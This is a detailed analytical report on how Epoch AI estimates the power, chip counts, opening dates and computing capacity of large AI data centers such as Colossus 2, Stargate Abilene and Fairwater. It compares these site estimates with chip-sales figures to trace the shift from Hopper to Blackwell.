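The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but at most sites it does not know the number of chips. It then has to assume a chip type and estimate the number from the power:

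Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. For Nvidia chips, the researchers calculate it from data sheets. For other makers' chips, they use a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from the design of Nvidia's GB200 rack.

The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin shows the full calculation. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates its IT power at 369 megawatts and its chips as Nvidia B200s. The published total matches the GB200 version of the chip, which uses 1,200 watts and has a peak FP8 speed of 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

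369,000,000 watts ÷ (1,200 watts × 1.74) ≈ 177,000 chips

177,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

8.8 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 446,000 H100e

Estimates of computing power based on a site's electrical power depend heavily on which chips are assumed. At Colossus 1, 200,000 Hopper chips account for 278 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.39 kilowatts each. For the nine buildings that Microsoft plans to add at Fairwater by 2028, Epoch AI projects almost twice as much computing power per megawatt as for the first building, so it must expect newer chips there. Applying these rates to the same 369 megawatts gives very different totals.

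| Chips assumed | H100e per megawatt of IT power | H100e at 369 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, as at Colossus 1 | 720 | 265,000 |
| Blackwell, as in the current estimate | 1,210 | 446,000 |
| Newer chips, as projected for the later buildings | 2,385 | 880,000 |

Mistaking Hopper for Blackwell would therefore raise the estimate by about 70%, even if the researchers had measured the power perfectly.

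### How accurate the power estimates are

According to equipment specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Errors in practice have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, it found its estimates nearly perfect. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

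These comparisons are not a fully independent test, because the researchers had adjusted the model after seeing larger errors against the same reference data. More cautiously, they expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the first Fairwater building, that means a range of about 264 to 517 megawatts.

For computing power, Epoch AI's 80% confidence range is a factor of 1.3 for sites that have held the record for size and 1.5 for all others. The range is narrower for the record-holders because more public information about them is available and Epoch AI has studied them more closely.

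At Abilene, different kinds of evidence gave similar figures for each building's total power. The researchers had six estimates, some from direct reports and others from their cooling and chip models. These ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. For IT power alone, they used the 103 megawatts per building that Crusoe had reported.

A later statement by Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, supports that figure. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), an Oracle executive told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, which total 618 megawatts. That is exactly 103 megawatts per building. Oracle and Crusoe work on the same project and may have used the same design figure, so the match is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

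The cooling model can also fail badly if the researchers misidentify the equipment. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, they initially mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. The model gave 1.5 gigawatts, about four times the present estimate of the building's IT power. The researchers caught the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed an error of 50%.

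Fairwater remained hard to estimate. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings there would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, but warned that these figures were more speculative than its others. The current projection is 2.3 gigawatts of IT power from 11 buildings in 2028. At the usual ratio of total power to IT power for large cloud companies, the first building needs about 440 megawatts in total, less than half the earlier forecast of roughly one gigawatt per building. However, the regional grid operator, MISO, planned for Microsoft to need 1,480 megawatts in the area in 2026, which suggests higher power use and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, does not fully fit its estimates.

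Cleanview's satellite work provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the site above one gigawatt in March 2026. Epoch AI's records for that month correspond to about 910 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 1.1 gigawatts in total. The two estimates agree if Cleanview's figure, like Epoch AI's total, includes cooling.

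### Deciding when a site is running

Measuring the delay between a chip's release and its use also requires an opening date, which satellite images rarely show exactly. At Abilene in September 2025, the first building looked finished and had many cars parked neatly outside, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. A few days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, and the researchers counted only the first building as fully operational. They used 24 December, the completion date in a Texas regulatory filing, as the second building's opening date because an image from mid-January was consistent with it.

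Buildings can look complete well before they are fully running. The third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked finished in late March 2026, but on 22 April Oracle described only 200 megawatts as operational, the capacity of two buildings. The researchers added a month and settled on 23 May as their estimate of when the third and fourth buildings became operational. At Fairwater, the first building looked complete in January 2026, and Microsoft announced in April that it was operational.

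Researchers estimate some dates by comparing a building with an earlier one at a similar stage of construction. Epoch AI counts Abilene's last two buildings as operational from 1 November 2026, although Oracle had given no date for them and the latest high-resolution image was from July. Epoch AI judged that the eighth building looked in March roughly as the third had the previous September, and the third had taken about seven more months. The last two buildings account for a quarter of the campus's estimated 1,019,000 H100e.

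Companies disclose less about Chinese sites, so Epoch AI looks for signs of activity in the cooling towers. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the opening of buildings in Inner Mongolia partly from the coloured traces that moving fans leave in satellite images, and treats water vapour as a sign that the towers are still working.

Chips also need power and cooling to run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lowers its estimate for the site from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e for part of autumn 2025, when the owner had removed some chillers and a new substation did not yet appear to be connected to the building. The estimate returned to 276,000 in November.

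Epoch AI expects its dates for record-holding sites to be within three months of the actual date 80% of the time, and its dates for other sites to be within six months. Errors of this size could entirely account for an apparent delay of three months, though a delay of a year would still be detectable.

### Inferred and disclosed chips

Researchers cannot see the chips, which is the method's largest weakness for studying chip generations. A cooling tower looks the same whether it cools Hoppers or Blackwells. At most sites, Epoch AI infers the chip type from its separate estimates of what each company has bought, assuming that chips begin operating one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site operational by the second quarter of 2025 uses B200s.

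The database therefore provides no independent measure of the deployment lag at these sites. The delay between the B200's first shipments and the opening of that Microsoft site appears short, but this largely reflects Epoch AI's assumption. If Microsoft had filled the building with H100s that it bought a year earlier, neither the images nor the permits would show it.

If companies take longer than a quarter to install their chips, the assumption will also cause the database to assign some sites a newer generation than they have and overstate their computing power. The older list of clusters tended to err in the opposite direction because it recorded new installations late. These errors may partly explain a disagreement between the two sources.

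Epoch AI estimates the chips that xAI owns from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and it derives some of its Amazon figures in a similar way. To avoid circular reasoning, it does not use those figures to infer the chips at the same companies' sites. The one-quarter delay is still an assumption, however.

An estimate of a site's computing power can change substantially when the inferred chips change. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, according to its public log of changes, *AI data centers updates* (2026). Its estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed.

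| Huawei Wuhu | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 97,000 | 53,000 |
| Power | 199 MW | 197 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 100,700 | 22,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Not listed | 33,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Not listed | 33,100 |
| Nvidia H20 | Not listed | 83,600 |

The old total for Wuhu was about 1.8 times the new one, a larger error than the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI allows for most sites. Almost half of the chips in the new estimate are H20s, the export version of Hopper, which each count as 0.15 H100e and together contribute about a quarter of the site's computing power. A week earlier, the database showed no Nvidia chips at Wuhu.

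Projections for unfinished sites can shift in the same way. In October 2026 the researchers named Meta as the likely owner of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and marked this as speculative. On the same day they revised the site's projection, changing many of the Rubin chips to older B300s. Its projected computing power fell by 39%, from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e, with no recorded change in electrical power.

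The most useful sites for studying hardware are the few whose owners have disclosed their chips, and Colossus 2 is the clearest example. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceX's filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the GPU servers. Multiplying this by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power. The filing also describes a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 more.

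The researchers then used images to check whether SpaceX had completed each phase. In September 2025 they counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, and by mid-October the gas turbines also looked ready. In June 2026 they estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900, close to the 946 megawatts they had calculated from the filing. They relied on the company's statement for the chip type and used the images as a separate check on the size and timing.

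A customer's figures provide a similar check on Colossus 1. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it said the site had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI considers that GPU count roughly consistent with the 230,000 reported earlier.

For many sites, companies disclose some details and the rest must be estimated. Microsoft said it would install hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips at Fairwater, according to heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"*, so the generation is known but the exact model and number are estimates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* bases its projections for OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States on their power and the trend in chips' energy efficiency, except at Abilene, where Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes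 a Chinese site where even the owner of the chips is uncertain.

| Site | Chip type | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Disclosed: H100, H200 and GB200 | Disclosed |
| Colossus 2 | Disclosed: GB200 and GB300 | Disclosed, with a minimum for the 2026 expansion |
| Stargate Abilene | Blackwell disclosed | Disclosed per building |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Blackwell disclosed, B200 inferred | Inferred from power |
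| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Inferred: Ascend 910C | Inferred from power |

Sites whose owners have disclosed their chips can provide evidence of the deployment lag that does not depend on Epoch AI's one-quarter rule. These sites are probably not typical, because companies prefer to announce their newest systems, so their delays may be shorter than those elsewhere.

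## The largest sites since 2024 and the chips they use

In June 2026, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI used estimates for individual sites to trace which data center was the largest at each date since August 2024, when the first chips at Colossus 1 started up.

### How fast the record has grown

| Date | Largest known site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 |
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 |
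| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| 23 June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| 14 October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 370,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| 27 February 2026 | Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 490,000 |
| 23 March 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| 28 May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

Cottier fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these figures, which assumes that the record grows by the same percentage each year. The best fit was growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months.

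With so few records, errors in individual estimates can change the fitted growth rate, so Cottier ran 1,000 simulations. Each one randomly varied the sites' capacities and opening dates within Epoch AI's expected errors, then identified the records again and refitted the line. The growth rate was 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile and 5.1 at the 95th. Over two years, these rates would multiply the record by about 5 and 26, respectively. Epoch AI describes the range of growth rates as illustrative, not a true confidence interval.

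Two of the nine records have since proved wrong. Meta houses many of the chips at Prometheus in weatherproof tents, and in May 2026 those tents were not yet receiving power from new gas plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now puts the site at 419,000 H100e from January until late summer, so it never passed New Carlisle. The May figure was too high by a factor of 1.8. The mistake had little effect on the growth rate, since refitting the line with current estimates, including the latest one for Colossus 2, gives growth of about 3.5 times a year.

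The original line also did well as a forecast. It reaches about 1.4 million H100e in late November 2026 and 1.46 million in the first week of December, and Epoch AI's late-November estimate for Colossus 2 was 1.475 million. But one match is weak evidence, and on 6 November Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, which corresponds to 1.11 million H100e, about a sixth below the line.

Epoch AI's forecast from construction plans was less accurate than the trend line. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, and projected that the next record would be 2.0 million at another site in October 2027. Colossus 2 grew well past 1.1 million within months.

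Cottier's growth rate of 3.3 times a year is higher than the 2.5 times that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to March 2025, but Cottier used only the single largest site, while Pilz and colleagues used clusters that ranked in the top ten when they opened. Sites could grow faster than clusters because a site can hold several clusters. The two periods also overlap by only seven months, and Cottier's begins with the building boom that followed ChatGPT.

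The number format probably explains little of the gap. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speeds and Cottier used 8-bit ones, but converting the records at Nvidia sites to 16-bit speeds would barely change their growth.

The records alone suggest that growth sped up but do not prove it, because Cottier's range of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year includes both the earlier rate and the 2.7 that Pilz and colleagues found for company-owned clusters. If the record had grown 2.5 times a year from the start of Cottier's line, it would have been about 760,000 H100e in late November, half of what Colossus 2 had.

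### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX formerly called xAI. The chip numbers through June 2026 come from SpaceX's stock market filing, and Epoch AI dated each stage from images of the power and cooling equipment.

| Date | Chips added | Total H100e | IT power | Estimated cost of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
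| 6 April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Late November 2026 | About 144,000 GB300, if the same type | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | Not available |
| February 2027 (August forecast) | About 138,000 GB300, if the same type | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

Land clearing next to the existing building began at the end of February 2025, and the first cluster was ready less than eight months later. That cluster opened about ten months after Blackwell's first volume shipments. The site then quadrupled in the eight months to June 2026, entirely with Blackwell chips.

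The increase in November is less certain, because the filing does not give a chip count for it. The figure of 144,000 is the extra computing power divided by the speed of a GB300. SpaceX's own reports support an expansion of about this size. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cites 1.4 gigawatts of company-wide capacity from SpaceX's second-quarter report. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives 1.7 gigawatts at 30 September. The difference, 300 megawatts, is what Epoch AI later added to Colossus 2. If all of SpaceX's growth was there, the new chips started up during the summer and the database recorded them about two months late.

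In September 2026, SpaceXAI planned to expand to nearly 1.44 million GPUs by the end of the year, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). This implies that about 780,000 were already running. Another 660,000 GB300s would add almost 1.7 million H100e, more than all of Colossus 2 had in late November. SpaceXAI was also building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring the systems fully online, so it could have the chips installed well before it can run them all.

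### The largest sites at the end of 2026

The first five rows below follow Epoch AI's late-November ranking. Most figures rounded to the nearest 10,000 come from the data behind the June analysis, and "forecast" marks expansions that were still in the future in June. Epoch AI has since added and revised many sites, so the order below fifth place is approximate.

| Site | Owner of chips | H100e | At this size since | Main chips | Basis for chip type |
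|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | By late November 2026 | GB200, GB300 | Disclosed to June 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | November 2026 | GB200, B300 | Blackwell disclosed, B300 inferred |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | October 2026 | Trainium2 | Disclosed for first buildings |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 30 November 2026 | B300 | Inferred |
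| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | June 2026 | GB200 | Disclosed |
| Madison Mega Site, Mississippi | Amazon | 510,000 | September 2026 (forecast) | Trainium | Inferred from owner |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | 490,000 | October 2026 (forecast) | Unknown | None |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 446,000 | April 2026 | B200 | Blackwell disclosed, B200 inferred |
| Google Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 310,000 | May 2026 | TPU | Inferred from owner |
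| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | 293,000 | October 2026 | TPU v7 | Epoch AI's listing |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 276,000 | November 2025 | H100, H200, GB200 | Disclosed |
| CoreWeave Denton, Texas | CoreWeave | 250,000 | June 2026 (forecast) | Unknown | None |
| Google Columbus, Ohio | Google | 220,000 | May 2026 | TPU | Inferred from owner |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | Google | 210,000 | October 2025 | TPU | Inferred from owner |
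| Microsoft Goodyear, Arizona | Microsoft | 210,000 | September 2025 | H100 and others | Older list, for part of the site |
| Meta Temple, Texas | Meta | 210,000 | September 2026 (forecast) | Probably Blackwell | Inferred from owner and date |
| Meta Jeffersonville, Indiana | Meta | 200,000 | June 2026 | Probably Blackwell | Inferred from owner and date |
| Meta Rosemount, Minnesota | Meta | 200,000 | June 2026 (forecast) | Probably Blackwell | Inferred from owner and date |
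| Amazon Ridgeland, Mississippi | Amazon | 170,000 | May 2026 | Trainium | Inferred from owner |
| Meta Kuna, Idaho | Meta | 170,000 | June 2026 | Probably Blackwell | Inferred from owner and date |

This ranking may omit a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that Epoch AI tentatively links to Meta. Its first three buildings were due in mid-November, but Epoch AI took that date from a local news report more than a year old. The Epoch AI change log lists 202,000 B300s for the finished site, or about 510,000 H100e, which would place it around sixth.

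At least three of the top five figures also depend on estimated opening dates. Abilene's total includes two buildings that Oracle had not yet confirmed. New Carlisle's total includes two that Epoch AI estimated to have opened in October, based on when their roofs were probably finished. The figure for Prometheus assumes that two gas power plants started on schedule by the end of November. On 31 August, infrared drone video showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents in the southern group, and Epoch AI put the whole site at 536,000 H100e. If the power plants are late, Prometheus has roughly that much and drops to fifth.

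By Epoch AI's estimates for early November 2026, New Carlisle had more electrical power than any other site it tracked, but about a quarter less computing power than Colossus 2. Amazon needs more chips and more electricity to reach the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* cites an October 2025 interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That count fits the first seven buildings, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000 H100e, so each chip counts as roughly 0.6 of an H100.

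Epoch AI's estimates give New Carlisle's last two buildings about 38% more computing power per megawatt than the first sixteen. Epoch AI may have assumed newer chips in those two, although its page lists only Trainium2.

Fairly specific evidence indicates that five of the 20 sites mainly use Blackwell chips: Colossus 2, Abilene, Prometheus and the two Fairwater sites. The four other Meta sites probably do too. Their first chips started up between December 2025 and June 2026, and Epoch AI lists B300s at the three Meta sites it updated in the autumn. Four sites use Google's TPUs and three use Amazon's Trainium chips. The main chip generation is uncertain at DayOne Nusajaya, Denton and Goodyear. Colossus 1 is the only site that clearly still relies mostly on Hopper.

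The shift to Blackwell is even clearer when measured by computing power. The 20 sites total about 9 million H100 equivalents. The five sites that most clearly use Blackwell chips supply half of that, while the 200,000 Hopper chips at Colossus 1 supply about 2%.

This change came mainly from new construction, since Colossus 1 still has its Hoppers. Microsoft also kept the older chips at a smaller site in San Antonio when it added newer ones. In its September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data, Globaia, a website that maps the sites, lists about 13,000 H100s there from 2024 and a similar number of B300s added in March 2026. The B300s supply more than two-thirds of the site's computing power.

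Work on a site can also begin before its chips are announced. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the first land clearing there to April 2023, eleven months before Nvidia announced Blackwell. The first two buildings opened with Blackwell GB200s in October 2025. Companies can install whichever chips are available near the end of construction, so a site that takes two and a half years to build can still open with the newest generation.

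None of these sites appears to run Rubin chips in large numbers. Rubin began shipping in volume only in autumn 2026, after most of the sites had reached their current size. The late expansions at Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus use B300-class chips, according to Epoch AI's records or forecasts, and Lake Mariner and New Carlisle do not use Nvidia chips. DayOne Nusajaya's chips are unknown and could include Rubins, but its expansion was due at the start of October. Given Nvidia's sales, companies must already have many Rubins, but they may still be installing them or may have put them at sites that researchers have not identified.

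### The count of December 2025 with later estimates

According to IFP's count of 7 December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful documented clusters used Hopper chips, including all of the top seven. Later estimates of the largest sites on that date differ greatly from this count.

| Site | H100e on 7 December 2025 | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | GB200 |
| New Carlisle | 300,000 | Trainium2 |
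| Colossus 2 | 278,000 | GB200 |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | Mostly Hopper |
| Amazon Madison Mega Site | 210,000 | Trainium |
| Google New Albany | 210,000 | TPU |
| Microsoft Goodyear | 210,000 | H100 and others |
| Microsoft Project Osmium | 150,000 | Unknown |
| Google Columbus | 140,000 | TPU |
| Stargate Abilene | 127,000 | GB200 |

Colossus 1, which filled the top three places in the older table, falls to fourth. It trails Colossus 2 by less than 1%, and New Carlisle's lead of 9% is well within the margin of error. Atlanta's lead of about 40% is larger than the factor of 1.3 that Epoch AI allows for error at record-holding sites. The chip types at the four leading sites are also fairly certain, because the owners have disclosed them.

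Extending the table to 20 places requires both of Epoch AI's datasets, because the newer one mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. The older one adds two Hopper clusters, Meta's with 100,000 H100s and Oracle's with 65,536 H200s. The other eight additions are Prometheus, a Microsoft site in San Antonio and six Google sites.

| Main chips | IFP's count, December 2025 | Same date, later estimates | December 2026 |
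|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 0 or not stated | 4 | 5, plus 4 probable |
| Google TPU | 0 or not stated | 8 | 4 |
| Amazon Trainium | 0 or not stated | 2 | 3 |
| Unknown or unclear | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The number of places held by sites using mainly Hopper chips thus falls from 18 to three, or to six if all three Microsoft sites whose chips are unclear also used mainly Hopper. Goodyear might have done so, since the older list has 100,000 H100s there, just under half of the site's later estimate.

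Most of the disagreement comes from sites missing from the older table. Of the 20 sites in the revised list, 16 do not appear to have been in the older table's top 20. Going by IFP's total of 18, they displaced 12 Hopper clusters, most with between 10,000 and 50,000 H100e. Earlier phases of Colossus 1 had taken two more places. The revised top 20 totals about 3.1 million H100e, compared with 881,000 in the surviving table after removing those two duplicates.

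Ten of the 16 missing sites belong to Google or Amazon, which the older list covered poorly. These ten use the companies' own chips, so they are not evidence of a shift to Blackwell.

IFP's result would therefore hold up better if only Nvidia sites were counted. Smaller Hopper clusters from the older list would return to the lower places, and Hopper could still be the main chip at about half of the top 20 sites. But the two largest sites would be Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2, which both use Blackwell, so IFP's claim about the top seven would still be wrong.

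The Atlanta, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene sites would all also qualify as clusters under Epoch AI's definition, which does not depend on the network.

Under a stricter definition of a cluster, Colossus 1 could have stayed in first place for longer. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still described Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational "single-coherent" cluster, meaning one whose chips can work together on one job. The article excluded Google because it trains across several data centers. Epoch AI's later estimates put New Carlisle ahead from June 2025, but its seven buildings may not have worked as a single cluster. Colossus 2 and Atlanta opened a month after the article, so it does not show which was the largest in December.

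IFP needed little hindsight for the leading sites. Amazon's figure of about 500,000 chips in Indiana was public by mid-October 2025. Two weeks later, Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic was using a million Trainium2 chips in several states. Crusoe had announced the start of the first phase at Abilene in September, and 404 Media had cited Epoch AI's finding of 110,000 working GB200s at one site.

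Some evidence came only later, such as SpaceX's 2026 filing, which confirmed the chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI dates Atlanta's opening to 14 October 2025, but that date could be off by up to three months, so the site might have opened after IFP's count. Later evidence affects the lower half of the list more, because the newer database covered only 13 sites in November 2025 and most of the Google sites in the revised top 20 were probably added after that.

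The revised list leaves out anything that opened after 7 December. Meta's Temple site began operating with 170,000 H100e on 9 December, and New Carlisle grew to 471,000 on 23 December. IFP's count fairly described its source documents, but those documents were several months behind the largest construction projects.

### Planned Rubin sites

Epoch AI estimates that the first very large Rubin sites will open in the second half of 2027. The figures below come from Globaia's September copy of Epoch AI's dataset, except for the chips and total at Cedar Rapids, which Epoch AI revised in late October.

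| Site | Expected date | Rubin GPUs | Other chips | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | August 2027 to March 2028 (first five buildings) | 201,000 | None listed | 1.78 million |
| Goodnight, Texas | October 2027 | 230,000 | 99,000 B300 | 2.28 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | November 2027 | 197,000 | 202,000 B300 | 2.25 million |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | January 2028 | 481,000 | None listed | 4.25 million |
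| Stargate UAE | January 2028 | 200,000 | 100,000 B300 | 2.02 million |

The dates come from construction progress, permits and company plans. Much of the chip information is inferred. Epoch AI expects the American Stargate sites other than Abilene to use Blackwell chips and later Rubin chips. Even who owns Goodnight is uncertain, though Epoch AI tentatively guesses Google.

These dates imply that most of the sites above will begin using Rubin about a year after its first volume shipments. They cannot be used to measure the deployment lag, however, because Epoch AI relied partly on the opening dates to infer which chips the sites will likely use.

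SpaceX could have large numbers of Rubins sooner. It plans to use the Vera Rubin platform for its 2027 expansion, and The Decoder reported in August that Musk wanted closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of that year. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company has since raised its target to about 13 gigawatts. By early November they had found 3.6 gigawatts under construction at several sites and identified locations for more than nine. In August, Epoch AI forecast only about 1.5 gigawatts for Colossus 2, with additional Blackwells rather than Rubins in its third building. Most of SpaceX's planned growth would therefore have to be at other sites or go beyond the expansion Epoch AI projected.

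Unless SpaceX expands faster, the record would fall below Cottier's line for most of 2027. The line reaches 3.9 million H100e at the start of October, when Goodnight would have about 2.3 million. In June, Epoch AI expected Cedar Rapids to bring the record back near the line in November, with 3.5 million, but the later revision to the site's chips removes much of that gain. Hyperion would reach 4.25 million in January 2028, when the line is at 5.2 million. In 16-bit training, Hyperion's planned chips would match fewer than 2 million H100s.

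### Large sites and large training clusters

The largest site may not contain the largest training cluster, because its owner may divide the chips among customers or use them for several jobs, even if one network connects all the chips. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor. If they share the site at the same time, none of them can use all 1.475 million H100e for a single training run.

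Companies can also combine sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes its Fairwater data centers as a network in which several sites support one training job. Together, the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites have about 1.2 million H100e, more than Abilene and about four-fifths as much as Colossus 2. But Microsoft would not necessarily use all of that computing power for one model. In June 2026, Epoch AI considered multi-campus clusters uncommon and had seen them demonstrated only below frontier scale.

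Google could rank much higher if neighbouring campuses counted as one site. Its Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster sites in Ohio together had about 520,000 H100e in Epoch AI's June data, enough for sixth place in the current table. Its sites around Omaha, including Council Bluffs and Lincoln, had a similar total. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis ranks Google's multi-campus clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top. SemiAnalysis places New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI expected it to be the first site to reach one gigawatt.

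## Chip sales and ownership figures

Site-by-site estimates covered less than half of the world's AI computing power in December 2026. Sales estimates also include chips in buildings nobody has identified, so they are a better guide to how much of the world's hardware belongs to each generation. Chipmakers rarely publish how many chips of each type they sell, so researchers work out most of the numbers from company accounts.

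Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of estimated deliveries by chip type and quarter. It covers Nvidia's chips since 2022, Google's since late 2022, and those of Amazon, AMD and Huawei since 2024.

### From revenue to chip numbers

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter, split into computing and networking. In the nine months to October 2025, computing brought in $111.0 billion of the $131.4 billion total. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounted for 95 to 99% of the computing revenue, with software and cloud services making up the rest.

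The researchers then divide each quarter's revenue among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion in Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. It said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data center computing revenue in the following quarter. Dividing the revenue for each chip by its average price gives the number sold. At the $37,000 that Epoch AI uses for a B200:

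$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 GPUs

297,000 × 2.53 ≈ 750,000 H100e

The price per GPU is uncertain. Analysts estimate that a GB200 rack costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but that includes networking and components from other companies. Epoch AI therefore uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, which gives 262,000 to 333,000 chips for the same $11 billion.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month later than calendar quarters. To convert between them, Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter, which slightly misdates sales of a new chip generation when they are growing fast.

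Estimates for other chipmakers are less certain. For Google's TPUs, the researchers start from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimate a price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon's chips have been the hardest to estimate. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that two Amazon sites held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, about half of all those in use. That calculation relied partly on satellite images, so it was not an independent check on the site estimates. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a sales figure that Amazon disclosed.

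### Nvidia's own count

According to Epoch AI, Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion by October, excluding China. His figure for Blackwell was 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so the usual count is 3 million.

Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Nvidia's figure, perhaps because the prices used in the model are too high or because customers bought more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed.

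The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI's researchers raised their price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's total. Their model attributes about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at Huang's average price of $25,000.

### How quickly Blackwell overtook Hopper

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, added up, show how the balance between the two generations changed. The Hopper figures include the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China.

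| Sold by | Hopper (million H100e) | Blackwell (million H100e) | Hopper's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 3.86 | 0.51 | 88% |
| End of March 2025 | 4.24 | 1.82 | 70% |
| End of June 2025 | 4.49 | 3.47 | 56% |
| End of September 2025 | 4.62 | 5.71 | 45% |
| 26 October 2025 | 4.65 | 6.41 | 42% |

Blackwell passed Hopper around the middle of August 2025, about eight months after its first volume shipments. It took longer to catch up in number of chips. At October's rate of sales, Blackwells would have outnumbered H100s and H200s by about the end of April 2026.

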